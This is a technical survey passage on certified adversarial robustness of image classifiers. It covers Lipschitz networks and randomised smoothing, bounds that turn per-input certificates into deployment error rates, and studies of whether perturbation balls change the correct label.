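Results are usually summarised as certified accuracy at radius ε, the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and certifies at that radius. This is a lower bound on robust accuracy, because a certificate can miss inputs that are robust. For ℓ2 balls, *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* names randomised smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the current leading methods.

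Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, built Lipschitz networks with up to two billion parameters, where most earlier ones had at most 32 million. The networks' certificates hold with certainty, apart from rounding error, and need no sampling. The table gives the paper's best results for each data set in per cent, with a dash where it reported none. CIFAR-100 has 100 labels instead of ten, and Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

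| Data set | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, with generated training images | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 | – |
| CIFAR-100, with generated training images | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 | – |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 | – |
| ImageNet, trained for the small radius | 57.0 | 41.2 | – | – | – |
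| ImageNet, trained for the large radius | 41.0 | – | – | – | 22.4 |

On CIFAR-10, the best 2025 network in their comparison, BRONet, had reached 78.3%, 67.4% and 54.5% at the three radii. The two ImageNet rows come from separately trained networks, and training for the larger radius lowered clean accuracy by 16 points.

These radii are ℓ2 distances. A radius of 36/255, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, lets each value change by only about 0.65 of a brightness step, so the 81.7% figure doesn't cover brightening the whole image by one step. A radius of 108/255 allows just under two steps per value.

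In 2019, Cohen and colleagues had already certified 37% of a sample of ImageNet photographs at radius 1, well above the 22.4% in the table. But their guarantee was statistical and took 100,000 evaluations per photograph. Later work on smoothing has partly aimed to reduce this computation. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a formula, and reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing at nearly ten times the speed.

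Differences of a few points between methods may be partly luck. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* trained ten small networks on handwritten digits, identical except for the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. Their clean accuracy averaged 99.47%, with a standard deviation of 0.057 points. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.007, α,β-CROWN certified an average of 54.3% of 100 test images, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. On the task of spotting frost in photographs of the surface of Mars, the standard deviation reached 11.8 points. The paper lists 11 studies that report gains of 2 to 10 points without confidence intervals.

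The digit result looks less dramatic when expressed as a radius. Mean certified accuracy fell from 81.6% at radius 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, so in this range a shift of about 0.001 in a network's typical radius, or a quarter of a brightness step, changes its score by about 29 points. The ten networks were trained with no term that rewards robustness, and networks trained to widen their margins may vary less. The experiment does not show that published gains are noise, but it is a good reason to report several seeds. Each certificate remains valid for the network that received it.

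Even with more precise certificates, we would still need to know how large the corruptions are. Shtoff (2026) makes this point in *The spectral neuron* about a model for tabular data whose prediction is an eigenvalue of a matrix built from the input features. The model has a bound on how much its prediction can change per unit change in each feature. Shtoff warns that such a bound can be vacuous, and that testing robustness requires a model of the corruption and enough domain knowledge to estimate its size realistically.

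He lacked that knowledge for a particle-physics data set, so he changed each feature by a random amount of up to half its standard deviation and compared how far the prediction moved with the limit. The limit was informative, but it became looser as the matrices grew. He did not attempt the test on a set of advertising records with anonymised features, because devising a reasonable corruption was even harder. His limit applies to a numerical prediction, but a classifier's certificate also needs information from outside the model, because m and L come from the network while ε has to come from measurements of the camera, the cable or the weather.

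## From a ball to a bound on the error rate

A certificate covers one input, but whoever operates a camera or sensor needs to know how often the classifier will be wrong in use. If all five assumptions of the neighbourhood model hold, the error rate is at most the robust error. If the assumptions sometimes fail, the bound must include an extra term for each kind of failure.

Let (x, x') be a random pair of a clean and a corrupted input from use. The answer f(x') can be wrong only if at least one of these statements is true:

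1. The corrupted input x' lies outside N(x). This has probability α, the exceedance probability.
2. The corruption changes the correct label, so that y(x') ≠ y(x). This has probability β, the label-change probability.
3. The classifier gives some point of N(x) a label other than y(x). Call such a clean input vulnerable.

If all three are false, the earlier chain of equalities linking f(x') to y(x') holds, so the answer is right. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of the three is true is at most the sum of their probabilities. The error rate is therefore at most α + β plus the probability that x is vulnerable.

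The robust error R is the share of vulnerable inputs under D, the distribution of the clean test data. The clean inputs behind the deployed ones may follow a different distribution, D'. The total variation distance TV(D, D') is the largest gap between the probabilities that D and D' assign to any one event. Since vulnerability is such an event, its probability under D' is at most R + TV(D, D'), and so

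error rate in use ≤ R + α + β + TV(D, D').

Suppose 20% of the clean test images are vulnerable, 5% of corrupted images fall outside the ball, 1% of corruptions change the correct label, and the two clean distributions are 0.03 apart. The error rate is then at most 0.20 + 0.05 + 0.01 + 0.03 = 0.29.

If α is 0.9 instead, the sum is 1.14, and the bound is useless because no error rate can exceed 1. Even with no vulnerable inputs and the other two terms at zero, the bound would be 0.9.

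The bound can be exact. In the earlier road-scene example, R was 10%, α and β were zero, and the share of mountain roads rose by 60 points on snowy days. The total variation distance is 0.6, so the bound is 0.70, which equals the error rate on those days. In other cases the sum counts some failures twice. If the 5% of images outside the ball all come from vulnerable scenes, perhaps because thick fog settles on the roads that are hardest to recognise, the bound can drop from 0.29 to 0.24.

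The value used for R must not be an underestimate. One minus the certified accuracy meets this requirement, apart from sampling error, but a robust error estimated by attack can be too low, which would make the sum too small.

The total variation term is the hardest to measure. Two finite collections of photographs usually have no image in common, so a direct comparison gives a distance of 1 even when both come from the same source. It is easier to collect clean images where the classifier will be used and measure the share that are vulnerable. This share replaces R + TV(D, D') in the bound.

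### One distance for the whole change

Bennouna and colleagues express the mismatch between clean and corrupted data as a single distance between distributions. Let z = (x, y) be a clean input with its correct label, z' = (x', y') a corrupted input with its correct label, and N a set of allowed differences. Their distance is

LP_N(D, D_use) = min over couplings of P( z' − z ∉ N ),

where D and D_use are now the distributions of labelled clean and corrupted inputs. It is the smallest share of probability that must move by more than N allows in order to turn D into D_use. In their experiments N allows the input to move within a norm ball and does not allow the label to change at all, so a changed label counts as leaving N.

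The union bound also applies to this distance. For any coupling, the answer at x' is correct if z' − z is in N and x is not vulnerable, so the error rate in use is at most R + LP_N(D, D_use). The distance is at most α + β + TV(D, D'), because one possible coupling matches D with D' as much as possible and then applies the actual corruption. In the numerical example, the distance is at most 0.09.

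LP_N can also be far smaller than α, because the minimum may come from pairing the images differently from the way the corruption did. Suppose a faulty buffer delivers every photograph one place late, and an answer counts as correct if it fits the photograph that arrives. Nearly every x' is far from the x the camera has just taken, so α is close to 1. But the buffer delivers the same photographs overall, so LP_N is 0 and the error rate does not change.

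When LP_N is 0, some coupling keeps every pair inside N, which is exact containment. If N is a norm ball of radius ε with labels fixed, this is the earlier condition W∞ ≤ ε applied to labelled inputs. When LP_N is a positive value λ, a share λ of the probability can move by any amount. The resulting set of distributions is called a Lévy–Prokhorov neighbourhood, after a classical distance in probability theory.

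Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, proved that two steps produce every distribution in this neighbourhood. The first moves each piece of probability by at most ε, and the second moves at most λ of the total probability anywhere. The size of the small movement, the choice of which inputs to displace and where they go may all depend on each other and on the original input. If λ = 0, only the small movements remain. If ε = 0, the neighbourhood consists of all distributions within a total variation distance of λ.

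### Limiting the average movement

A third approach, usually called Wasserstein robustness, limits how far inputs move on average. Bennouna and colleagues include in it the 2017 work by Sinha, Namkoong and others on certified distributional robustness. The Wasserstein distance here is the smallest mean distance between x and x' over all couplings, whereas W∞ limits the largest distance.

The table compares four neighbourhoods for 32×32 colour images, using ℓ2 distance and ignoring labels. It assumes that the clean images lie far from one another, so pairing them differently does not reduce the mean movement. An image with every value at 0.5 is 27.7 away from a black frame, so replacing 1% of such images with black frames gives a mean movement of 0.28.

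| Neighbourhood | Every image moves 0.4 | Every image moves 0.6 | 1% of images become black frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every movement at most 0.5 (W∞) | allowed | excluded | excluded |
| Total variation at most 0.01 | excluded | excluded | allowed |
| Lévy–Prokhorov, ε = 0.5 and λ = 0.01 | allowed | excluded | allowed |
| Mean movement at most 0.5 (Wasserstein) | allowed | excluded | allowed |

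The last two rows agree in the table but differ in other cases. If half of the images move by 0.9 and the rest do not move, the mean movement is 0.45, but half of the images have left the ball. Conversely, in the Lévy–Prokhorov neighbourhood, the displaced 1% can move any distance within the input space, so the mean movement can be arbitrarily large if sensor readings are unbounded.

A limit on the mean does give a limit on α, by Markov's inequality. Let ρ be the mean distance between x and x'. Pairs farther apart than ε contribute at least α × ε to this mean, so α × ε ≤ ρ, and therefore

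α ≤ ρ/ε.

With ρ = 0.1 and ε = 0.5, at most 20% of the corrupted inputs can lie outside the ball. This bound is often very pessimistic. If every input moves by exactly 0.1, the bound is still 20%, although no input leaves the ball. If ρ is at least ε, the bound gives no information.

The error-rate inequality holds for every radius, so an analyst can compute the bound at several radii and use the lowest. A larger ball lowers α but raises the robust error. For the LipNeXt network on CIFAR-10, the table shows the sum of the uncertified share at each radius and ρ/ε, for two assumed values of the mean movement ρ, with β and the total variation distance set to zero.

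| Radius | Uncertified share | Bound if ρ = 0.02 | Bound if ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 0.183 | 0.325 | 0.537 |
| 72/255 | 0.314 | 0.385 | 0.491 |
| 108/255 | 0.442 | 0.489 | 0.560 |

The best radius depends on the corruption as well as the network. When the mean movement is 0.02, enlarging the ball adds more to the bound than it removes. When it is 0.05, the middle radius gives the lowest bound, but that bound on the error rate is still nearly one half.

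### From a finite sample to the whole distribution

So far R has been the robust error over the whole clean distribution, which nobody can observe. Robust error measured on the training sample underestimates R. Bennouna and colleagues explain why by splitting the gap between an adversarially trained network's test loss and training loss into two parts.

One part of the gap is ordinary overfitting, in which the network adapts to peculiarities of the perturbed training images that fresh images lack. The other part exists because the perturbations depend on the network. Suppose engineers train two networks on separate samples and test the first on fresh images. Perturbations aimed at the first network raise its loss at least as much as perturbations aimed at the second, because they are by definition the worst ones for it. Training prepares the network for the perturbations that were worst on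 the training images, so a change in the perturbations adds to the gap.

The proof requires the trained network and its attacker to be in equilibrium, so that neither could improve by changing alone. This condition holds for convex problems such as logistic regression but is not guaranteed for neural networks, for which the result is a plausible explanation supported by experiments. In a replication on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, the lowest error of ordinary adversarial training on attacked test images was 46.8%, and the error had risen to 53.9% after 200 passes through the training data.

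To obtain a training objective that does not understate the test loss, Bennouna and colleagues train the network against a larger set of distributions. They use α for the share of training examples that someone may have altered arbitrarily, not for the exceedance probability. They first take every distribution within LP_N distance α of the n observed examples, and then every test distribution within a Kullback–Leibler divergence r of any of those. The divergence measures how unlikely a sample resembling one distribution would be if it were drawn from another, so r allows for random variation in sampling. The objective is the largest expected loss over all these test distributions. With r = 0 and α = 0, it is the usual adversarial-training loss.

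Their finite-sample theorem states that, with probability at least

1 − (4/δ)^m × e^(−rn),

the objective is at least as large as the true test loss, for all settings of the network's weights at once. Here δ is a safety margin. The altered share of the training data must be at most α − δ, and the perturbations at test time must stay a distance δ inside N. The number m counts how many balls of radius δ are needed to cover the space of possible examples.

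The formula does not contain the number of weights, which is an advantage for large networks, but m can be enormous. If all 32×32 colour images are possible and δ = 0.1, covering the space takes 5^3072 ℓ∞ balls, a number with more than 2,000 digits. The probability in the theorem is then far below zero for any data set that could exist. The guarantee is informative only when the possible examples occupy a very small part of the space or when n grows without limit.

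The method did better in practice than this calculation suggests. Bennouna and colleagues trained on a quarter of CIFAR-10 with 10% of the labels flipped, and attacked the test images within an ℓ2 radius of 0.1. Their method had a mean error of 36.6%, compared with 40.6% for ordinary adversarial training. Its training loss was also an upper bound on the test loss with high probability, which was not true of the other methods whose losses they compared.

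Test images that were not used to train or choose a finished classifier are enough to bound its error, so a guarantee over all possible weights is unnecessary. If 2,000 of 10,000 such images are vulnerable, the 95% upper limit on R is about 20.7%.

### Sets of labels instead of one label

Researchers in conformal prediction have used Lévy–Prokhorov neighbourhoods to derive a closely related result. Conformal prediction returns a set of labels and guarantees that the set contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It scores how badly each label fits the input, collects the scores of the correct labels on a calibration sample, and includes every label whose score is below roughly the 90th percentile of those scores. The guarantee normally requires new inputs to resemble the calibration sample.

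Aolaritei and colleagues worked out how much the guarantee weakens when the new inputs come from a Lévy–Prokhorov neighbourhood instead. Suppose the scores can shift by up to ε, a share λ of them can change arbitrarily, and q is the threshold for including a label. The lowest possible coverage, meaning the probability that the set contains the correct label, is

F(q − ε) − λ,

where F(s) is the probability that an unshifted score is at most s. The term F(q − ε) has the same role here as robust accuracy in the error-rate inequality, and λ again counts in full. Some distributions in the neighbourhood come as close to this value as one likes, so the result cannot be improved without further information.

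To restore the guarantee, the threshold must be set at a higher percentile, plus ε. With 1,000 calibration examples, a target of 90% and λ = 0.05, the method uses the 95th percentile. The theorem gives coverage of at least 950/1001 − 0.05, or 89.9%, and a small correction raises this to 90%. If λ is 0.10 or more, no finite threshold can guarantee 90% coverage, because the arbitrary changes alone can cause all of the 10% of failures that the target permits.

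The ε in this formula refers to scores. If the score is Lipschitz with constant k, moving an input by ε changes its score by at most k × ε. Aolaritei and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits and ImageNet photographs, adding random noise to every value and corrupting 1% to 5% of the labels. Standard conformal prediction lost more coverage as the corruption grew, while the corrected version stayed at or above 90%. But the Lipschitz constants estimated from data gave a loose bound, so the researchers set k to 2 after finding that this was enough. The reported coverage is therefore an experimental result that the theorem alone does not guarantee for these inputs.

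They also used iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, with test photographs from new camera locations. Light, background, vegetation and the frequency of each species differed. Some combinations of ε and λ gave 90% coverage with an average of about seven labels out of 182. Aolaritei and colleagues found these combinations by trying a range of values on the test photographs, and left estimating them automatically to future work. A user at a new location would have no labelled photographs on which to repeat the search.

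*When Environments Shift* (2026) extends this approach to safe planning in changing environments, using the same two corrections. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) strengthens the guarantee. The earlier theorem averages over all the calibration samples a user might have drawn, so an unlucky sample can give lower coverage. The newer version holds with high probability for the particular sample the user has. Both papers still take ε and λ as given.

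### Covering the settings of a corruption

Calian and colleagues replace distances with the settings of a corruption program. Each setting φ defines a function c_φ that corrupts an image in a particular way, such as blurring it by a certain amount. They write α for the unknown distribution of settings in use and β for a known distribution that the trainer can sample from. These are unrelated to the exceedance and label-change probabilities above, so it is clearer to call them the real and the simulated settings.

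Their assumption of exact corruption coverage requires that any group of settings with positive probability in use also has positive probability in the simulation, and that the simulated corruptions leave the correct label unchanged with probability 1. If N(x) is the set of all simulated versions of x, the assumption implies that the exceedance and label-change probabilities are both zero.

Under this assumption, Calian and colleagues show that the expected error under the real corruptions falls to zero as the training set grows. They consider two-class problems and assume that one of the available classifiers is perfect and that training finds the best one. The result holds whether the trainer draws the simulated settings at random or searches for the worst setting for each image.

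Exact coverage does not require simulated corruptions to occur at realistic frequencies. This makes the assumption easier to satisfy but less informative about finite training sets. Suppose heavy fog accounts for half of the real corruptions but only one in a million of the simulated ones. The assumption still holds, but a trainer who draws 50,000 simulated images at random has only about a 5% chance of seeing any heavy fog. A search for the worst setting does not depend on these frequencies, provided it can find heavy fog when that is the most damaging setting.

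Calian and colleagues also relax the assumption to inexact coverage, where the simulation does not fully cover the real corruptions. To estimate the mismatch, they measured how closely two image-to-image networks could reproduce each of the 15 corruption types in CIFAR-10-C, using structural similarity, a score for how alike two images look. The score measures how good the approximation is on average, not the share of real corruptions that fall outside N(x), which the error-rate inequality requires.

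### Measuring how often inputs leave the ball

Estimating the exceedance probability α requires paired data, in which each scene is recorded with and without the corruption. For a noisy cable, an engineer can send known images and compare them with what arrives. For fog, a fixed camera can photograph the same street in clear and foggy weather. Cars and shadows will have moved between the two photographs, which adds to the measured distance, so the estimate of α will tend to be too high.

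Suppose an engineer fixes ε in advance, collects 300 independent pairs and finds that none exceeds it. If the true exceedance probability is α, the chance of this result is (1 − α)^300. This chance falls to 5% at α = 0.0099, so the 95% upper limit on α is about 1%. When no pair exceeds ε, the limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of pairs, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 pairs. If three of the 300 pairs exceed ε, the upper limit rises to about 2.6%.

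The engineer can also set the radius ε to the largest distance among the 300 pairs. More than 1% of future distances can exceed this value only if all 300 measured distances were among the smallest 99%, which has a probability of at most 0.99^300, or 4.9%. The limit of about 1% therefore still holds. However, this radius may be so large that the classifier can be certified on few inputs, and the certified bound on the robust error would then be high.

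The pairs must be independent. If fog density stays the same within each morning, three hundred frames from ten foggy mornings provide little more information than ten observations. With ten independent pairs and no exceedance, the upper limit is 26%.

The limit also applies only to the source of corruption that the engineer measured. If fog causes 95% of the corruptions in use, with an exceedance probability of at most 1%, and unmeasured frost causes the other 5%, the overall limit is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05, or about 6%, most of it from the frost. If the limits on R and α each hold with 95% confidence, the union bound gives only 90% confidence that both hold.

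An exceedance probability of 1% is small enough for a classifier that handles inputs one at a time, but it can be too large when a guarantee requires many records to stay inside their balls at once. Maity (2026), in *A Geometric Theory of Robust Fairness Audits*, considers audits that compare the prediction for one person with the predictions for the most similar people in a data set. Maity proves that the group of similar people stays the same if every record in the data set moves by less than a quarter of the difference in distance between the farthest person in the group and the nearest person outside it. When the movements are random, the chance that the group changes is therefore at most the chance that at least one record moves that far. If each of 1,000 records independently has a 1% chance of doing so, at least one almost certainly will, so the bound is close to 1 and therefore uninformative.

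If the engineer has correct labels for a representative sample of corrupted inputs, counting the classifier's mistakes on them is simpler than using any of these bounds and usually gives a lower figure. The exceedance probability is useful when such labels are missing, because measuring distances does not require them. It depends only on the corruption and the ball, so the same pairs can be used for every classifier that has certificates at that radius. The bound also stays valid if the corruption later becomes more damaging inside the ball, as long as inputs leave the ball no more often than before.

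## When the label changes inside the ball

A larger radius leaves fewer corrupted inputs outside the ball, but it may exceed ε*(x), the distance from x to the nearest input whose correct label differs from y(x). Accidental corruptions may never produce such an input, but training a classifier to give the same answer throughout such a ball still trains it to ignore changes in the picture that alter the correct label.

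### Class separation

Class separation is the smallest distance between two examples with different labels. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, call a distribution r-separated if this distance is at least 2r. Balls of radius r around differently labelled examples can then touch but not overlap, so one classifier can be correct on all of them.

Yang and colleagues constructed such a classifier. It returns the class of the example nearest to the input. Suppose x' lies at a distance t from a picture of a frog, with t less than r. The nearest frog is at most t away from x', and every ship is at least 2r − t away, which is more than r, so the classifier returns "frog". Pydi and Jog's condition for zero robust error, that two classes be at least 2ε apart, is therefore sufficient as well as necessary, apart from possible ties at the edge of the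 balls.

Yang and colleagues then measured the ℓ∞ distance from each training and test image in four data sets to the nearest training image with a different label. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet's classes. The last column gives half of the smaller distance, which is the largest radius at which none of the balls overlap.

| Data set | Usual radius | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Largest radius without overlap |
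|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.11 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.05 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.09 |

The SVHN figures leave out three of the 73,257 training images, namely a duplicate pair with conflicting labels and one very noisy image. Restricted ImageNet has a few similar cases.

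So at the usual radii, the positions of these examples allow perfect robust accuracy. Yang and colleagues concluded that accuracy fell short because training methods produced functions that change too fast near the examples or generalise poorly to new images. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also attributes the difficulty to learning robust classifiers that generalise, and emphasises the amount of training data.

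Class separation can also be used to choose a test radius. Siedel and colleagues point out that the obvious alternative, the size at which people begin to notice a change, is hard to justify as an exact threshold. In an earlier paper, *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022), they derived the radius from the smallest class separation in the data set and measured how much accuracy a classifier loses under random corruptions of that size. They consider this loss avoidable because Yang and colleagues had shown that a classifier without it exists. They also found that training on randomly altered data could slightly improve accuracy, which supports their view that accuracy and corruption robustness need not conflict.

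### What lies between the examples

The loss is avoidable only if the correct label stays the same throughout the ball around each example, and class separation does not measure this. Suppose a weather data set has two temperature readings, 2 °C labelled "no frost" and −10 °C labelled "frost". The readings are 12 degrees apart, so balls of radius below 6 do not overlap. A classifier that assigns the label of the nearer reading switches at −4 °C and has perfect robust accuracy on both readings at any such radius. But frost begins at 0 °C, so the classifier is wrong between −4 °C and 0 °C. The true limit ε*(x) for the 2 °C reading is therefore 2 degrees.

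A third reading of −1 °C would have reduced the measured separation to 3 degrees. More data can lower the smallest distance but never raise it, so the separation of a sample is only an upper limit on the separation of the distribution. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem is about the whole distribution, while they measured only particular images. They argue that close pairs must at least be rare, because none turned up in the test sets. That inference is reasonable for clean images, but the ball also contains altered images that would never appear in a clean data set.

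### People relabel digits inside the ball

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) searched for such images around 100 random MNIST test digits. For each one, a program slightly rotated, shifted, sheared and resized training images of other digits to find a close match. It then made the test digit look more like that match, either by changing few pixels or by changing each pixel by at most 0.3 or 0.4. One of the researchers also altered 50 test digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit.

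Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the raters agreed on a new label. All raters agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90% agreed on each of the other two.

| Limit on the change | Label changed, by program | Label changed, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Few pixels (about 26 of 784 on average) | 55% | – |
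| ℓ∞ radius 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| ℓ∞ radius 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Yang and colleagues found that every MNIST test digit is at least 0.812 from any training digit with a different label, so balls of radius 0.4 around them do not overlap. Yet a person with an image editor could nearly always turn one digit into another within that radius. MNIST digits are centred and straightened, so the data set lacks many images that people would still read as digits, which makes its class separation misleadingly large.

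Tramèr and colleagues also tested a network with certificates at radius 0.4 for 87% of the MNIST test set. On the 100 program-made images at that radius, the network returned the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the human raters only 63% of the time. On the handmade images, it agreed with the raters 12% of the time. The certificates were valid, but the correct label had changed for many of these images.

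A digit in pure black and white shows how a classifier can stay constant on such a large ball. If ink is 1 and blank paper is 0, changing each pixel by up to 0.4 leaves every ink pixel at 0.6 or above and every blank pixel at 0.4 or below. A classifier that rounds each pixel to 0 or 1 therefore recovers the original digit exactly, but people also see the grey strokes that the rounding removes.

Networks that were more robust to the original kind of attack did worse on these images. Where a change of 0.3 had altered the human label, an ordinary network agreed with people 33% of the time, and a network adversarially trained at radius 0.3 never did. Such disagreement follows almost by definition if a network is constant on the ball. More surprisingly, a network trained at radius 0.2 also did worse than the ordinary network on changes of 0.3 and above, which lie beyond its training radius. Adding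 rotated and shifted digits to the training data brought the networks closer to the human labels, but those trained at large radii still did worse than the ordinary one.

These label changes come from a deliberate search, so the percentages do not estimate the label-change probability β for a dirty scanner or a noisy cable.

### The standard radius on CIFAR-10

MNIST radii of 0.3 and 0.4 are large, but researchers generally assumed that the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255 was too small to change what people see. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Their best network kept 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 attacked test images. Three team members labelled these 2,629 attacked images, noting whether their confidence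 was high or low, and then labelled the clean versions. The language model GPT-4 was the fourth rater.

The raters were about 25% less accurate on the attacked images than on the clean ones, so the low resolution of CIFAR-10 alone does not explain their mistakes. Bartoldson and colleagues classed an image as valid if at least two of the four raters, or one with high confidence, gave the original label. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, about 280 images, most raters gave the same wrong label as the network. The others no longer showed any object clearly.

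Without the invalid images, the network's accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%. Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated that people would score about 90% on the whole attacked test set, assuming they correctly labelled all 7,371 images that the network got right. Projected accuracy for larger networks and data sets levelled off at the same figure. The study had only three human raters, all from the research team, so its percentages are rough.

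More balls may contain a label change than the study suggests. AutoAttack searched for images that would mislead the network, and people saw at most one altered image from each ball. A search for images that people would label differently, like the one on MNIST, might find more. Even the existing count suggests that class separation is a poor guide to labels, since balls around CIFAR-10 examples of different classes do not overlap until the radius is more than three times 8/255.

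*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports a similar but informal observation at 8/255. At a lecture, participants who chose from a limited set of classes agreed with the attack's target label. A short list of options makes agreement easier, so this is weaker evidence than the CIFAR-10 study.

Easily visible changes can also leave the label intact. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), six people classified photographs from ten ImageNet classes under a geometric mask. The mask setting was the one that had been most effective against some of the models. Their mean accuracy was above 93% at every difficulty level.

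### Why no single radius works

Tramèr and colleagues illustrate the problem with a photograph of a goldfinch. Replacing the bird with a pineapple changes the image by an ℓ2 distance of 19, and random noise of the same ℓ2 size is imperceptible. A classifier should change its label for the pineapple and keep it for the noise, but an ℓ2 ball centred on the photograph either contains both images or excludes both.

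The problem would not arise if the distance always put inputs with the same label closer together than inputs with different labels. Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing such a distance is as hard as the classification task, because a program using this distance and one labelled example per class could classify any new input perfectly by finding the nearest example.

Muthukumar and colleagues make the same point about common corruptions. They made four versions of an ImageNet photograph of a rose hip. Three had Gaussian noise, motion blur or stronger colour saturation, and the fourth was altered so far towards another class that its label changed. All four changes have an ℓ∞ size of 240/255, so any ℓ∞ ball large enough to include the three harmless corruptions also includes the image whose label changed.

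### Measuring a change by its direction

Muthukumar and colleagues replace the norm with a measure called projected displacement. Let u be a direction, meaning a vector with an ℓ2 length of 1. They call u unsafe at x if moving far enough along it changes the correct label. Let g(x, u) be the distance one can travel from x along u before the label changes, and let ⟨δ, u⟩ be the distance that a change δ moves the input along u. The threat of δ at x is then

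threat(x, δ) = max over unsafe u of [ max(⟨δ, u⟩, 0) / g(x, u) ].

Any change δ that alters the label has a threat of at least 1, because it points in an unsafe direction and extends at least as far as the point where the label first changes in that direction. The neighbourhood of all changes with a threat below 1 therefore satisfies label preservation.

For example, suppose the inputs are points in a square where both coordinates run from −10 to 10. The correct label is A when the first coordinate is below 2 and B otherwise, and x is the point (0, 0). Moving 3 units to the right has a threat of 3/2 = 1.5, and moving 3 units to the left has a threat of 0. Moving 3 units up has a threat of 0.75, because it covers about 2.12 units along the diagonal that runs up and to the right, and the label changes about 2.83 units along that diagonal. A threshold of 1 excludes only the move to the right,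 although all three moves have the same ℓ2 and ℓ∞ length.

Even if every label is known, the measure can reject harmless changes. Moving 5 units up has a threat of 1.25, although every point on that path has label A.

For photographs, nobody knows all the unsafe directions or where the label changes along them. Muthukumar and colleagues approximate these directions with the directions from x to training images of other classes. They use 50 images from each class and set g(x, u) to half the distance from x to the image in direction u. The threat is then at most 1 exactly when x + δ is at least as close to x, in ℓ2 distance, as to every selected image of another class. The method therefore assumes, like the classifier of Yang and colleagues, that the label changes halfway between examples.

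In the two-dimensional example, suppose the only training point with label B is (4, 0). The threat of moving 3 units to the right is still 1.5, but the threat of moving up any distance falls to 0. The value of 0 is correct as long as the points above x really have label A.

### Results on ImageNet corruptions

Muthukumar and colleagues applied 30 types of corruption at five severities to 5,000 ImageNet photographs. For changes that alter the label, they used the differences between pairs of photographs from different classes. On average, many harmless corruptions were as large in ℓ∞ distance as these changes of class. Projected displacement separated the two groups much better, and did about as well as DreamSim, a distance learned from human judgements of similarity. A photograph of a lionfish, with the corruptions at severity 5, gives the following values:

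| Change | ℓ∞ size | Threat |
|---|---|---|
| Change of class | 0.90 | 3.30 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.88 | 0.51 |
| Saturation | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Motion blur | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| JPEG compression | 0.51 | 0.12 |
| Brightness | 0.47 | 1.41 |
| Fog | 0.61 | 1.87 |
| Snow | 0.82 | 2.53 |

A threshold of 1 includes noise, blur, saturation and compression and excludes the change of class. No ℓ∞ radius could do this without also excluding other harmless corruptions. But the threshold also excludes brightness, fog and snow, which don't change what the photograph depicts. Muthukumar and colleagues attribute high values for severe weather and digital corruptions to the loss of most of the image's signal. Another possible reason is that these corruptions lighten or grey the whole picture, which moves it towards pale photographs of other classes.

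Raising the threshold to 2.6 would include the snow, but it could also allow an entirely different photograph to replace the lionfish. The halfway rule guarantees only that the step from x to a selected image of another class has a threat of at least 2.

Extra information about the task, such as a mask that marks the main object, can refine the measure. In one example from Muthukumar and colleagues, using the mask lowered the threat of a change confined to the background from 1.4 to 0 and raised the threat of a change to the object from 0.68 to 1.78.

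They also measured the accuracy of six robust ImageNet classifiers against attacks with an ℓ∞ radius of 16/255, before and after shrinking the attacks to a threat of at most 16/255. Accuracy rose from 25% to 32% for the best classifier and from 4% to 17% for the weakest. Some increase is to be expected, because the second test allows only a subset of the changes in the first. Its threat limit of about 0.06 is also far below 1, the value at which the label changes in the theory, and it did not use attacks designed for the new neighbourhood.

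### Dependence on the training examples

Only the exact measure guarantees that the label is preserved. The approximation can miss a label change if no selected training example lies in that direction, or if the label changes before the halfway point. In the two-dimensional example, suppose points with a second coordinate above 2 also have label B, but the training set contains none of them. Moving 3 units up then changes the label but has a threat of 0. A training example at (0, 4) would raise the threat to 1.5.

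Muthukumar and colleagues chose the number of examples so that replacing any training image with one from another class would have a threat above 1. On ImageNet this took at least 20 examples per class. The requirement is a sensible minimum, but it tests only replacing one whole photograph with another, as do the label-changing cases in their main experiment. Neither test shows whether the measure detects small changes to an image that alter its label, like those Tramèr and colleagues found.

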